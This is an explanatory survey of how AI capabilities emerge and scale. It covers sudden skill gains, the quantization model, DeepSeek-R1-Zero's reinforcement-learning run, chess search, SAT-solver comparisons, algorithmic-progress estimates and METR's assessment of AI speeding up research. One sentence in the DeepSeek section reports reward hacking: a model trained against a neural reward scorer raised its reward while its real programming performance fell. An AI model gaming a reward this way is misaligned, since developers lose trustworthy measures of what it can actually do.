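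This is stronger evidence than a coincidence in timing, because the skill appeared when the researchers changed the patterns. It suggests that the earlier model could already do most of the rest of the task and mainly lacked the ability to take information from the right places. They got similar results on three other tasks, including continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. However, each main test used a single example. The timing varied between examples of the same task, and the most important heads overlapped only partly between examples, though more than expected by chance.

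The advantage of larger models may depend on the skill, since Aoyama and colleagues found no such advantage for induction heads. Baherwani and colleagues found that the ability to complete a word using its earlier appearance in the text, which relies on induction heads, came early even in small models.

They used an artificial task to find out why some patterns are harder to learn. The network reads a row of 16 random bits (zeros and ones) and has to produce a second row. Each bit in the second row is one if three particular bits of the first row include an odd number of ones, and zero otherwise. The network isn't told which three, and there are 560 ways to choose them. If it uses only two of the three, it does no better than guessing.

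The network's performance stayed flat for long periods, then improved suddenly as it found the bits for another position. When the researchers pushed the attention weights towards the correct bits, it learned the task almost at once. Patterns using about half the bits were the hardest, and there are 12,870 ways to choose eight bits out of 16. With rows of 32 bits, networks learned almost nothing in 10,000 updates except the simplest patterns, which used one bit or all of them.

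Adding attention heads helped. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches separately for a useful pattern, so having more heads raises the chance that one will find it. If they are right, making a model larger is partly a way of making more attempts. Adding layers either made no difference or made the results much worse.

A different design helped far more. MLP-Mixer, a type of network first used for images, learns fixed proportions for combining information from different positions, while a transformer recalculates those proportions for every text. On the bit task, MLP-Mixer learned about ten times as fast as a transformer. It did worse at predicting the next rows of cellular automata, where the same local rule applies at every position and MLP-Mixer probably had to learn it separately for each one. So the amount of computing needed for a skill depends heavily on how well the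 software suits the task.

### How many small jumps make a smooth curve

Sudden gains in many small skills could still add up to a smooth fall in a model's overall loss. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes this hypothesis, which Schaeffer and colleagues discussed. It also assumes that networks learn the most frequently useful skills first and that larger networks have room for more.

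Suppose, for example, that the first skill is needed for 1/2 of all predictions, the second for 1/6, the third for 1/12, and skill number k for 1/(k × (k + 1)). These shares add up to one. Suppose the loss on each prediction is one until the network learns the skill needed for it, and zero afterwards. After the network learns the first n skills, the average loss is 1/(n + 1).

| Skills learned | Average loss | Fall in average loss from the next skill |
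|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

Learning the hundredth skill lowers the average loss by only 0.0001, too little to see on a graph. But on a test that needs only that skill, the network goes from getting every question wrong to getting every one right. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, the average loss also falls smoothly as networks grow.

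The general version of the model assumes that the kth most common skill matters for a share of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1). After a network has learned the n most common skills, the remaining removable loss is roughly proportional to n^−α. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for loss against size in the Pythia models. At that value, a network would need about 4,200 times as many skills to halve the removable loss, because there are so many rare skills and each contributes so little.

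Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with 500 parts, similar to the bit task but with some parts much more common than others. Networks learned each part suddenly, and generally learned the common ones first, while the overall loss followed a power law. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, got a similar result with 64 tasks. The drop in combined loss was 22.6 times as broad as the drop on a typical single task. When a task needed two skills, its loss dropped in two steps.

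These experiments show that sudden gains can add up to a smooth curve, but they used tasks built from separate parts. The evidence from real text is mixed. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) grouped pieces of text whose loss changed in similar ways during training, and found sudden gains that the average had hidden. But when Michaud and colleagues compared models of different sizes, the loss on most individual tokens fell at several sizes instead of dropping once. They suggest that most predictions use many skills, but acknowledge that learning might be gradual. Some of the sudden drops might be noise, since they had only one run at each size. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that Michaud and colleagues' formula usually underestimates how fast loss falls with longer training.

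In the simplest version of the model, the order of learning depends only on how often the training text calls for each skill. Real models also learn skills in a fairly similar order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tracked 91 simple tasks in nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The orders in which the models reached a fixed score had an average correlation of 0.81, even though the models had trained on different mixtures of text. Copying came first and multi-step arithmetic came late. Chance seems to affect when a model learns a skill, and sometimes whether it does, more than it affects the general order.

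### Forecasting when a skill will appear

Michaud and colleagues suggested that researchers could forecast a skill by estimating how often the training text requires it. More recently, Liu and colleagues predicted how models would improve on simple combined tasks, such as changing a verb's form and then putting it in capitals, by using other tasks that produced similar activity inside the model. They did not test the models on the combined tasks during training, and their predictions accounted for 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model.

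Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. The ability to continue repeated sequences appeared between 5,650 and 7,400 updates into training. An attention head that attends to the previous token always formed first, typically 975 updates earlier, or about 15% of the run. The timing of this head predicted almost perfectly the order in which the runs learned the skill. A rule based on loss predicted the order equally well, but only 50 updates in advance. In a second language, where attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons, the head also formed in all ten runs that could not learn the skill. Combining the head's formation with early changes in the model's predictions removed these false alarms.

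This evidence comes from small models and simple skills. In February 2026, before either study appeared, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated that researchers could not yet tell whether new methods would make it easier to forecast skills that appear suddenly. Howe's method requires a known early sign, which most skills lack. It also requires repeated training runs to calibrate the forecast, but companies usually train their largest models only once.

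## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: longer reasoning that came from trial and reward

Nearly all the language models described so far learned only by predicting text. A company can train such a model further by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and a program rewards the successful ones. *DeepSeek-R1*, a report published by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, describes two models. DeepSeek-R1 was built for the public, and people partly designed its conversational style of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason at length through trial and reward, with no worked examples of reasoning during this training, so it is the better test of what behaviour appears without anyone designing it.

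The run also comes close to a test of compute alone, because the model's size, the reward and the method stayed the same while the amount of training grew.

### The training loop

DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model, meaning one trained only to predict text. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter for each token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, somewhat more than Google used to train PaLM.

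DeepSeek then collected problems whose answers a program can check: about 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in competitive programming, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and 15,000 logic puzzles. It left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems. Each prompt included a short instruction to reason first and then give a final answer, with markers around each part, but no guidance on how to reason. A program compared the final answer with the known one or, if the answer was code, ran it against a set of tests. The model received a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a further reward for using the markers.

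The next part of the step compares the 16 answers to the same problem with each other. The method is called group relative policy optimisation, and it gives each answer a score A:

A = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, leaving aside the reward for format. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, it scores +3.87, so a rare success counts for more. Training then adjusts the parameters to make every token in the answers with positive scores a little more likely, and every token in the others a little less likely. A limit on the size of each change and a penalty for moving too far from a recent version of the model keep training stable.

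If all 16 answers are wrong, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. At 0.01%, the chance is about one in 600.

The reward depends only on the result, so every token in an answer receives the same score. A phrase such as "let me check that" becomes more likely if answers containing it tend to be right more often than other answers to the same problem. This happens without anyone having to notice that checking is useful. Hillis's sorting programs improved in much the same way, through random variation and a test that he supplied.

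### Higher scores and longer answers

DeepSeek tracked the model's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. The model's average score started at 15.6%. The January report gave its later score as 71.0%. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version published in *Nature*, gave 77.9%. Human contestants averaged 37.8%. On a separate set of problems in five grades of difficulty, the model soon solved more than 90% of the easier ones, while its score on the hardest grade rose from about 55% to 90% over the run.

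During training, R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The model began to re-check its reasoning, drop an approach that was failing and try another. Guo and colleagues counted ten words that often mark such passages, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found they became five to seven times as common. The word "wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. In the best-known example, the model was working on an equation with nested square roots when it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and started over.

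According to the revised text of *DeepSeek-R1*, the team doubled the maximum length of an answer at step 8,200 of 10,400, and both the score and the average length jumped at that point. Guo and colleagues' claim that the growth in length was "driven only by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications" is therefore too strong. The new limit may also explain part of the surge in "wait", which came at about the same time. It can't explain the gradual growth in length before step 8,200, and by then the score had already risen several-fold.

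The training also led DeepSeek-R1-Zero to sometimes mix Chinese and English in one chain of reasoning, which made it hard to read. The reward did not depend on readability, so the training did not discourage this.

### Habits that were there beforehand

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's typical answers did not include re-checking before this training, but the model may already have been capable of it. In the supplement to their paper, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the base model was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including many passages of written-out reasoning, and on some web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models. To test whether exposure to such answers mattered, the team applied the same kind of training to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before OpenAI's first reasoning model came out in September 2024. It scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the standard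 version, which had learned from worked examples. So a model does not need to be trained on another reasoning model's output to improve this way, though it may still have learned to check and correct itself from people's writing.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found such passages in a base model with 7 billion parameters. They picked examples from 2,048 answers to hard AIME problems. In one, the model had to work out how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of the listed items. It got a negative number, noted that this was impossible and started again. Its second attempt also ended in a contradiction, but its third gave the right answer, 73.

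The example is good evidence that the model re-checked its work but poor evidence that it reasoned soundly, because it made two arithmetic mistakes that cancelled out. It added the four groups of owners and got 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracted 805 instead of 905.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested whether habits like these affect how much a model gains from training. They trained two models of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 training steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

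Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already checked its results, backtracked, set intermediate goals and worked backward from the target far more often than Llama. Gandhi and colleagues therefore trained Llama briefly on examples of these habits and repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then did as well as Qwen or better. Examples with wrong answers worked as well as correct ones, as long as they showed the habits. When the examples contained only filler text of the same length, Llama's score stayed at about 30 to 35%, so training on longer text alone was not enough.

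This experiment is stronger evidence than a collection of passages because the researchers changed the habits and the gain changed too, but it covers only two small models and one number game. Size also seemed to matter somewhat, since a Llama model with 70 billion parameters showed more of the habits than the small Llama model, though it still rarely backtracked.

### One try and many tries

A model might have a habit and still be unable to solve a problem. To find out whether training lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before, researchers compare two scores. The single-try score is the average chance that one answer is right. The many-try score, usually written pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is right.

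Training can raise a model's single-try score while lowering its many-try score. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the first 20% of the time and the second 2% of the time. Its single-try score is 11%. In 256 tries it is almost certain to solve the first problem and has a 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ = 99.4% chance of solving the second, so its many-try score is nearly 100%. If the trained model solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second, its single-try score rises to 45%, but its many-try score falls to 50%.

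Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this in many models and tests. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 competition problems and also tested it on 821 problems it had not been trained on.

| Training steps | Practised problems, one try | Practised problems, 256 tries | New problems, one try | New problems, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
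| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The single-try score on new problems nearly tripled, while the many-try score fell by about five percentage points. Given many tries, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but does not add new ones.

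Some of the correct answers could be lucky guesses, since AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the successful answers to the hardest problems, and for most of those problems they found at least one valid line of reasoning from both the base and the trained model. They also found the same pattern in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is very hard.

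The evidence that the base model catches up is stronger than the evidence that training makes the model worse. After 150 steps, the many-try scores had hardly changed, and on an easier test they had risen slightly. The later decline may come partly from training too long on too few problems. Each step used 128 problems, so by step 450 the model had seen each of the 2,000 about 29 times. Between steps 150 and 450, its single-try score rose by 16 points on the problems it trained on but by only 3 on new ones.

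### Can longer training go further?

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do. Their run lasted 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek's, and the largest base models they tested had 32 billion parameters. Their result therefore does not necessarily apply to DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

More steps alone may not help, because the model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle, since the problems that most require new reasoning have no successful attempts to reward. It proposes a curriculum, in which a model practises problems in a graded order. Similarly, the evolving Z80 programs rarely solved cubic polynomials without solving easier ones first.

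*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues more directly for new skills. It proposes that a model can practise simple sub-tasks that it sometimes gets right, then combine them into chains of reasoning that the base model did not produce. It also cites experiments in which training clearly raised many-try scores on artificial tasks, where researchers can control what a model already knows. Those results show that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model under favourable conditions. They are weaker evidence about ordinary mathematics, where researchers cannot easily separate the component skills or tell which ones the model has already learned.

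Part of the disagreement is about what "new" means. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, however small, and Yue and colleagues concede that an astronomical number of random tries would solve anything. If a model has a one-in-a-hundred chance of finding a solution on each try, a test with 256 tries will find it 92% of the time. If the chance is one in a million, the test will almost always miss it. If training raised that one-in-a-million chance to one in two, most people would say the model had gained an ability, even though the solution was always possible.

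The single-try score matters more when nobody checks the answers, as when an agent works for hours without supervision. The gain in that score from training is large and undisputed.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the source of that gain. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, and its single-try score on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. They then ran both models together on the same text, letting the base model write as usual but inserting the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed on the most likely next token.

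They were needed at only about 4% of tokens, and the combination scored 18.4%, achieving about 90% of the gain. Its answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's and almost the same length as the trained model's. So the base model could do most of the writing, and could continue a long argument once it had been steered into one.

But 4% of an average answer is about 250 tokens, and the trained model determined both where to step in and what to write. Simple substitutes did much less. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, gave about a third of the gain, and fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not supply the rest. Zhang and colleagues also tried making the base model's likely answers even more likely, which helped on easier problems but brought no consistent gain on the AIME. The training had therefore also taught the model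 which less likely choices to make, and when.

The combination also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 tries, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. This supports Yue and colleagues' view that ordinary training discards some useful lines of reasoning along with the bad ones.

### What the training run depended on

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training took 512 processors about 198 hours, at a cost Guo and colleagues put at $202,000. The model wrote 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million in total. The training raised its score on the contest from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the model came to reason at much greater length and check its work more often. No one programmed those habits or asked for them, so they are emergent in the broad sense, even if the base model had occasionally shown them before this training.

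The same procedure did not work on every model. DeepSeek first tried it on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on the AIME. Their answers became repetitive as they grew longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve. Qwen2-Math-7B, which its developers had specialised in mathematics, also gained from similar training with only 7 billion parameters, so what a model has already learned can apparently make up in part for its smaller size.

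A smaller model can also have the capacity for better reasoning than it finds through its own attempts. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME. The same model scored 72.6% when DeepSeek instead trained it to imitate answers from DeepSeek-R1. Yue and colleagues found that imitating a stronger model also raised scores over many tries, unlike the reinforcement learning they tested.

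The reward mattered as much as the amount of training. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to score DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers, because a model can learn to exploit the scoring network's mistakes. When the team used such a network to reward helpfulness in other training, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell, so more compute would only have made that model better at earning high scores.

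The extra compute made good reasoning, which had been occasional in the base model, usual in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It perhaps also produced some reasoning that the base model would almost never have produced. The base model supplied the language, the mathematics and at least the beginnings of the reasoning habits. Training used checkable answers to determine which habits to reinforce, and the problems had to be hard enough that careful work helped but easy enough for the model to solve sometimes.

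## Chess programs and language models: how much came from hardware and how much from better methods

R1-Zero improved while DeepSeek changed little except the amount of training. Over longer periods, methods and hardware both improve, so it is hard to tell which caused the progress. Researchers have tried to separate their effects in chess, logic problems and language models.

### Searching deeper in chess

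A chess program chooses a move by looking ahead. It tries each legal move, each reply to that move and so on, which produces a branching tree of positions. At some depth it stops and scores each position with an evaluation function, a formula that weighs factors such as the remaining pieces and the safety of the king. It then works backward through the tree, assuming that each player will choose the best move available. Programmers measure depth in plies, where one ply is a move by one player.

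A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so searching one ply deeper multiplies the work by about 35. Pruning avoids much of this work and still selects the same move as a full search. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level, then finds that the opponent could answer a second move with a reply that wins its queen. It can reject the second move without examining the other replies, because the opponent would choose that reply or a better one.

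Pruning saves the most when the program happens to examine the best moves first:

| Depth in plies | Positions without pruning | Positions with ideal pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3.0 million |

Even with ideal pruning, searching one ply deeper multiplies a chess program's work by about six on average, so a computer a thousand times as fast can search only about four plies deeper.

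In the late 1970s Ken Thompson had his chess machine Belle play series of twenty games against a copy of itself that searched one ply deeper. The program was otherwise identical, so the experiment tested the effect of extra computing with a fixed method. Between three and nine plies, each additional ply added roughly 200 Elo rating points. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76%. Other researchers repeated the experiment with their own programs, and the deeper version scored between 70% and 80%.

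The gain from searching one ply deeper shrinks as the search gets deeper. Thompson's ratings rose more slowly at greater depths, but twenty games are too few to measure this change well. Heinz (2000) had the commercial program Fritz 6 play 17,150 games against itself at depths from 5 to 12 plies. The deeper version won less often as both versions searched further, and more games ended in draws. Games between two versions of one program may also exaggerate the value of depth, since both have the same weaknesses and the deeper one finds everything the other does.

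### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997, used 480 custom chess chips to examine about 200 million positions a second. In 1980, Belle examined about 160,000 a second. Programs of that time typically had to examine 5.5 times as many positions to search one ply deeper, so a 1,250-fold increase in speed would add just over four plies. If each ply added 200 rating points, the total gain would be more than the gap between a master and the world champion, though each ply probably added less at that depth.

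Deep Blue contained a good deal of both search and human knowledge, though Sutton counts the match as a victory for search over knowledge. Its evaluation function had about 8,000 features, which the team adjusted with help from grandmasters. After an earlier version lost to Kasparov in 1996, IBM roughly doubled the speed and extended the evaluation function for the rematch, so the improved result doesn't show which change mattered more.

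In the first game of the 1996 match, Deep Blue gave up a pawn for no immediate return, which Kasparov took for a sign of human-like judgement. He later learned that it had calculated far enough ahead to win the pawn back. He said of these machines that quantity had become quality. Nobody had written that sacrifice into the program, so it was emergent in the broad sense. But the same procedure produced weaker moves when it looked fewer moves ahead, and its goal came from the rules of chess.

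Later programs reached the same standard with far less hardware. According to a 2020 estimate, Stockfish 8, a program released in 2016, could play at about Kasparov's 1997 level on an ordinary desktop processor from 1994. Much of the improvement came from more selective search, which spends less time on unpromising moves. In *Computer Chess Strength*, an online discussion among chess programmers, one participant said that searching an extra ply in such programs added only about 50 Elo points but often took less than twice the time. A faster computer therefore gains many more plies than it would have in Belle's day, but each ply adds less playing strength.

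### Old programs on new computers

The most direct way to compare hardware with methods is to run old programs on new hardware and new programs on old hardware. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) did this in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, using programs that solve logic problems. Each problem is a long list of conditions on variables that can be true or false, and the program has to find values that satisfy every condition or prove that none exist. Even 100 variables have about 10³⁰ possible combinations of values.

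Since the late 1990s, when most of these programs, called solvers, reach a contradiction, they identify the earlier choices that caused it and add a condition that rules out that combination. One failed attempt can therefore eliminate an enormous number of others, whereas a failed hash in Bitcoin mining rules out only the input that was tried.

Fichte and colleagues ran three older and three newer solvers on a computer from 1999 and one from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

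| Solver | Year | Problems solved, 1999 computer | Problems solved, 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |

On average, the new solvers on the old computer solved 94 problems and the old solvers on the new computer solved 80. Each group solved 124 problems when counting every problem that at least one of its solvers could do. Fichte and colleagues concluded that better methods mattered at least as much as better hardware.

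The averages also show why nobody can divide the credit exactly. Old solvers on the old computer solved 53 problems. The new computer alone added 27 and the new solvers alone added 41, but the two together added 138. About half of the total gain therefore appeared only when both changed. Hardware accounts for 20% of the gain if we count the computer upgrade first, and 70% if we count the solver upgrade first. These percentages also depend on the choice of problems and the time limit.

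This is partly because programmers write for the machines they have. MapleSat19 won a solver competition in 2019 and was the best of the six on the new computer, but on the old computer it solved fewer problems than siege did on the new one. Fichte and colleagues suspected that its developers had tuned it closely to modern hardware.

They also tested solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style to represent different periods. The simplest, which backtracks after a failure without learning from it, solved six problems on the old computer and four on the new one, so twenty years of better hardware did not help it. Adding a step that simplifies each problem beforehand raised its result on the new computer to 45. Knuth's solver that learns from failure solved 31 problems on the old computer and 98 on the new one. This is good evidence for the method reading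 of the claim, because how much the hardware helped depended heavily on the software.

The balance between hardware and better methods differs between fields. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparison of solvers from about 2001 and 2020 for linear programming, which finds the best plan under limits such as budgets and capacities. Better methods made the solvers 9 times as fast, and better hardware made them about 20 times as fast. On a harder version of the problem, where some quantities must be whole numbers, better methods made them 50 times as fast. Many problems that had been practically unsolvable also became solvable, which a speed-up factor can't measure.

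### Measuring the compute that better methods save

Swapping old and new hardware and software is harder with language models than with chess programs, because training a modern model on old hardware would take far too long. Researchers instead ask how much compute an older method would need to match a newer one. If the old method needs 10²¹ operations to reach a given loss and the new method needs 10²⁰, the new method has cut the compute required by a factor of ten.

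Ho and colleagues estimated this from 231 published results for language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles and a standard collection of news text. They fitted a scaling law in which the passage of time acts like extra parameters and extra text:

L = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the time in years. The other letters are constants from the fit, including a and b, which measure how fast methods improve. If a is 0.7, for example, a model built with methods one year newer performs like a model about twice as large built with the older methods.

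"Algorithmic progress in language models" found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, methods become about 2.8 times as efficient each year. The paper still concluded that growth in compute had contributed more to progress than better methods had.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that Ho and colleagues' estimate implies a total efficiency gain of about 22,000 times, while compute grew roughly ten-million-fold. If the two gains multiply, methods account for about 38% of the progress on a logarithmic scale and compute for 62%. The paper also cites a critique that newer models were usually larger too, so some of the gains this kind of fit attributes to methods may have come from size. Correcting for this might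 lower the estimate by a factor of about ten.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the price of using a model to reach a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 13 a year. The price of computing has fallen far more slowly, so cheaper hardware explains only a small part of this drop. The figure can't be compared directly with the eight-month halving, because a company can make a model cheaper to run by spending more on its training.

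### Gains that depend on scale

Ho and colleagues' main formula assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every size. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small networks and removing improvements one at a time. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the tested improvements reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 21.7, so the contributions overlapped even at one size. Adding generous estimates for improvements they could not test brought the total to about 76, far short of 22,000.

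The researchers attributed most of the missing progress to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Before transformers, the leading language models were often LSTMs, which read a text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. In these experiments, the transformer's advantage grew with size. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

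A small difference between the exponents of two scaling laws can make the advantage of a better method grow with compute, even if neither method changes. Suppose one method's loss falls as C^(−0.08) and another's as C^(−0.10), where C is the compute, and the two losses are equal at C = 1. To match the second method's loss at compute C, the first needs C^1.25, which is C^0.25 times as much compute. That factor is 10 when C is 10,000 and 100 when C is 100 million.

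Gundlach and colleagues extended their measured curves to the compute typical of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations. They estimated that moving from LSTMs to transformers gave a 352-fold gain at that scale, and that a better balance between model size and training text, as in DeepMind's Chinchilla, gave a further 3.7-fold gain. These two changes made up 88% of the estimated total gain of 3,360-fold, measured on a logarithmic scale. The largest network in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the totals depend on a very long extrapolation, but the direct measurements alone show that the gain is not constant.

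If the estimate is roughly right, much of what looked like steady improvement in methods was the growing advantage of the transformer, a design published in 2017, as companies ran it on larger and larger hardware. The measured rate of progress also depends on which older design is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large transformers that all use mixture of experts, a technique in which each token passes through only part of the network. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, but relative to ordinary transformers it stays at about a factor of two, so the measured rate of progress is zero.

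*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) describes a similar problem in programs that classify pictures. Methods became twice as efficient every 7.7 months, judged by the compute needed for 60% accuracy. The same calculation for 88% accuracy gave 0.67 months.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a simple formula to show what happens in an extreme case. The conventional assumption is that capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is the training compute. The alternative is

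capability = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) means the smaller of the two. With A and T both at 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, because there is too little compute to use the better methods. Raising T to 1,000 as well brings capability to a million. Under this formula, a brilliant idea can be worthless until the hardware catches up.

Hardware also affects which ideas researchers discover. If a method helps only in large models, a small experiment will make it look unimportant or harmful, and a laboratory with little compute may discard it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore expect limits on compute to slow the discovery of methods as well as their use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that developers may have invented methods suited to large models partly because they expected to build such models, and that they might look for different methods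 if hardware stopped growing.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the effect matters less for current forecasts than these historical totals suggest. He expects that AI companies compare methods every few months, and that compute grows too little in that time to distort the comparison much. He is guessing how companies make these measurements, though, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

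### When AI does part of the research

Compute can also lead to better methods, because AI systems now do some of the work of inventing and testing them. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent about eleven weeks examining this at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on models, computing, staff and AI use.

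METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from other companies gave 1.4.

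METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. A rise in the index alone could not establish this share, since a new method can also speed up progress. For instance, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which people had developed.

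Outsiders cannot check how METR arrived at the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material includes estimates of progress in methods, intermediate measurements and details of possible bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot check that conclusion either. METR took no payment from Anthropic but had free use of its models for the work, and it acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that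 person's work. Some published evidence supports the doubling, so it is credible but uncertain, and the share due to AI is even less certain.

If AI did cause most of the doubling, it must have made research much more than twice as fast. Suppose growth in training compute used to improve a company's models by a factor of four a year, measured in equivalent compute, and better methods by another factor of four, for a total factor of 16. Doubling the rate of progress would raise the yearly factor to 16 × 16 = 256. If training compute still supplies only a factor of four, better methods must supply a factor of 64, which used to take three years.

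Research on methods also requires experiments, which use compute. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) assumes that research output depends equally on labour and on computing for experiments, so output grows with the square root of labour if computing stays on its previous trend. Tripling output then takes nine times the labour. After allowing for the easiest ideas running out, Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates a labour speed-up of perhaps ten times. Anthropic staff informally reported about twelve. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because her figure depends on a very simple model and theirs on personal impressions.

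Another estimate is based on the amount of code. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), also of METR, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output if the new code is as good and concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions.

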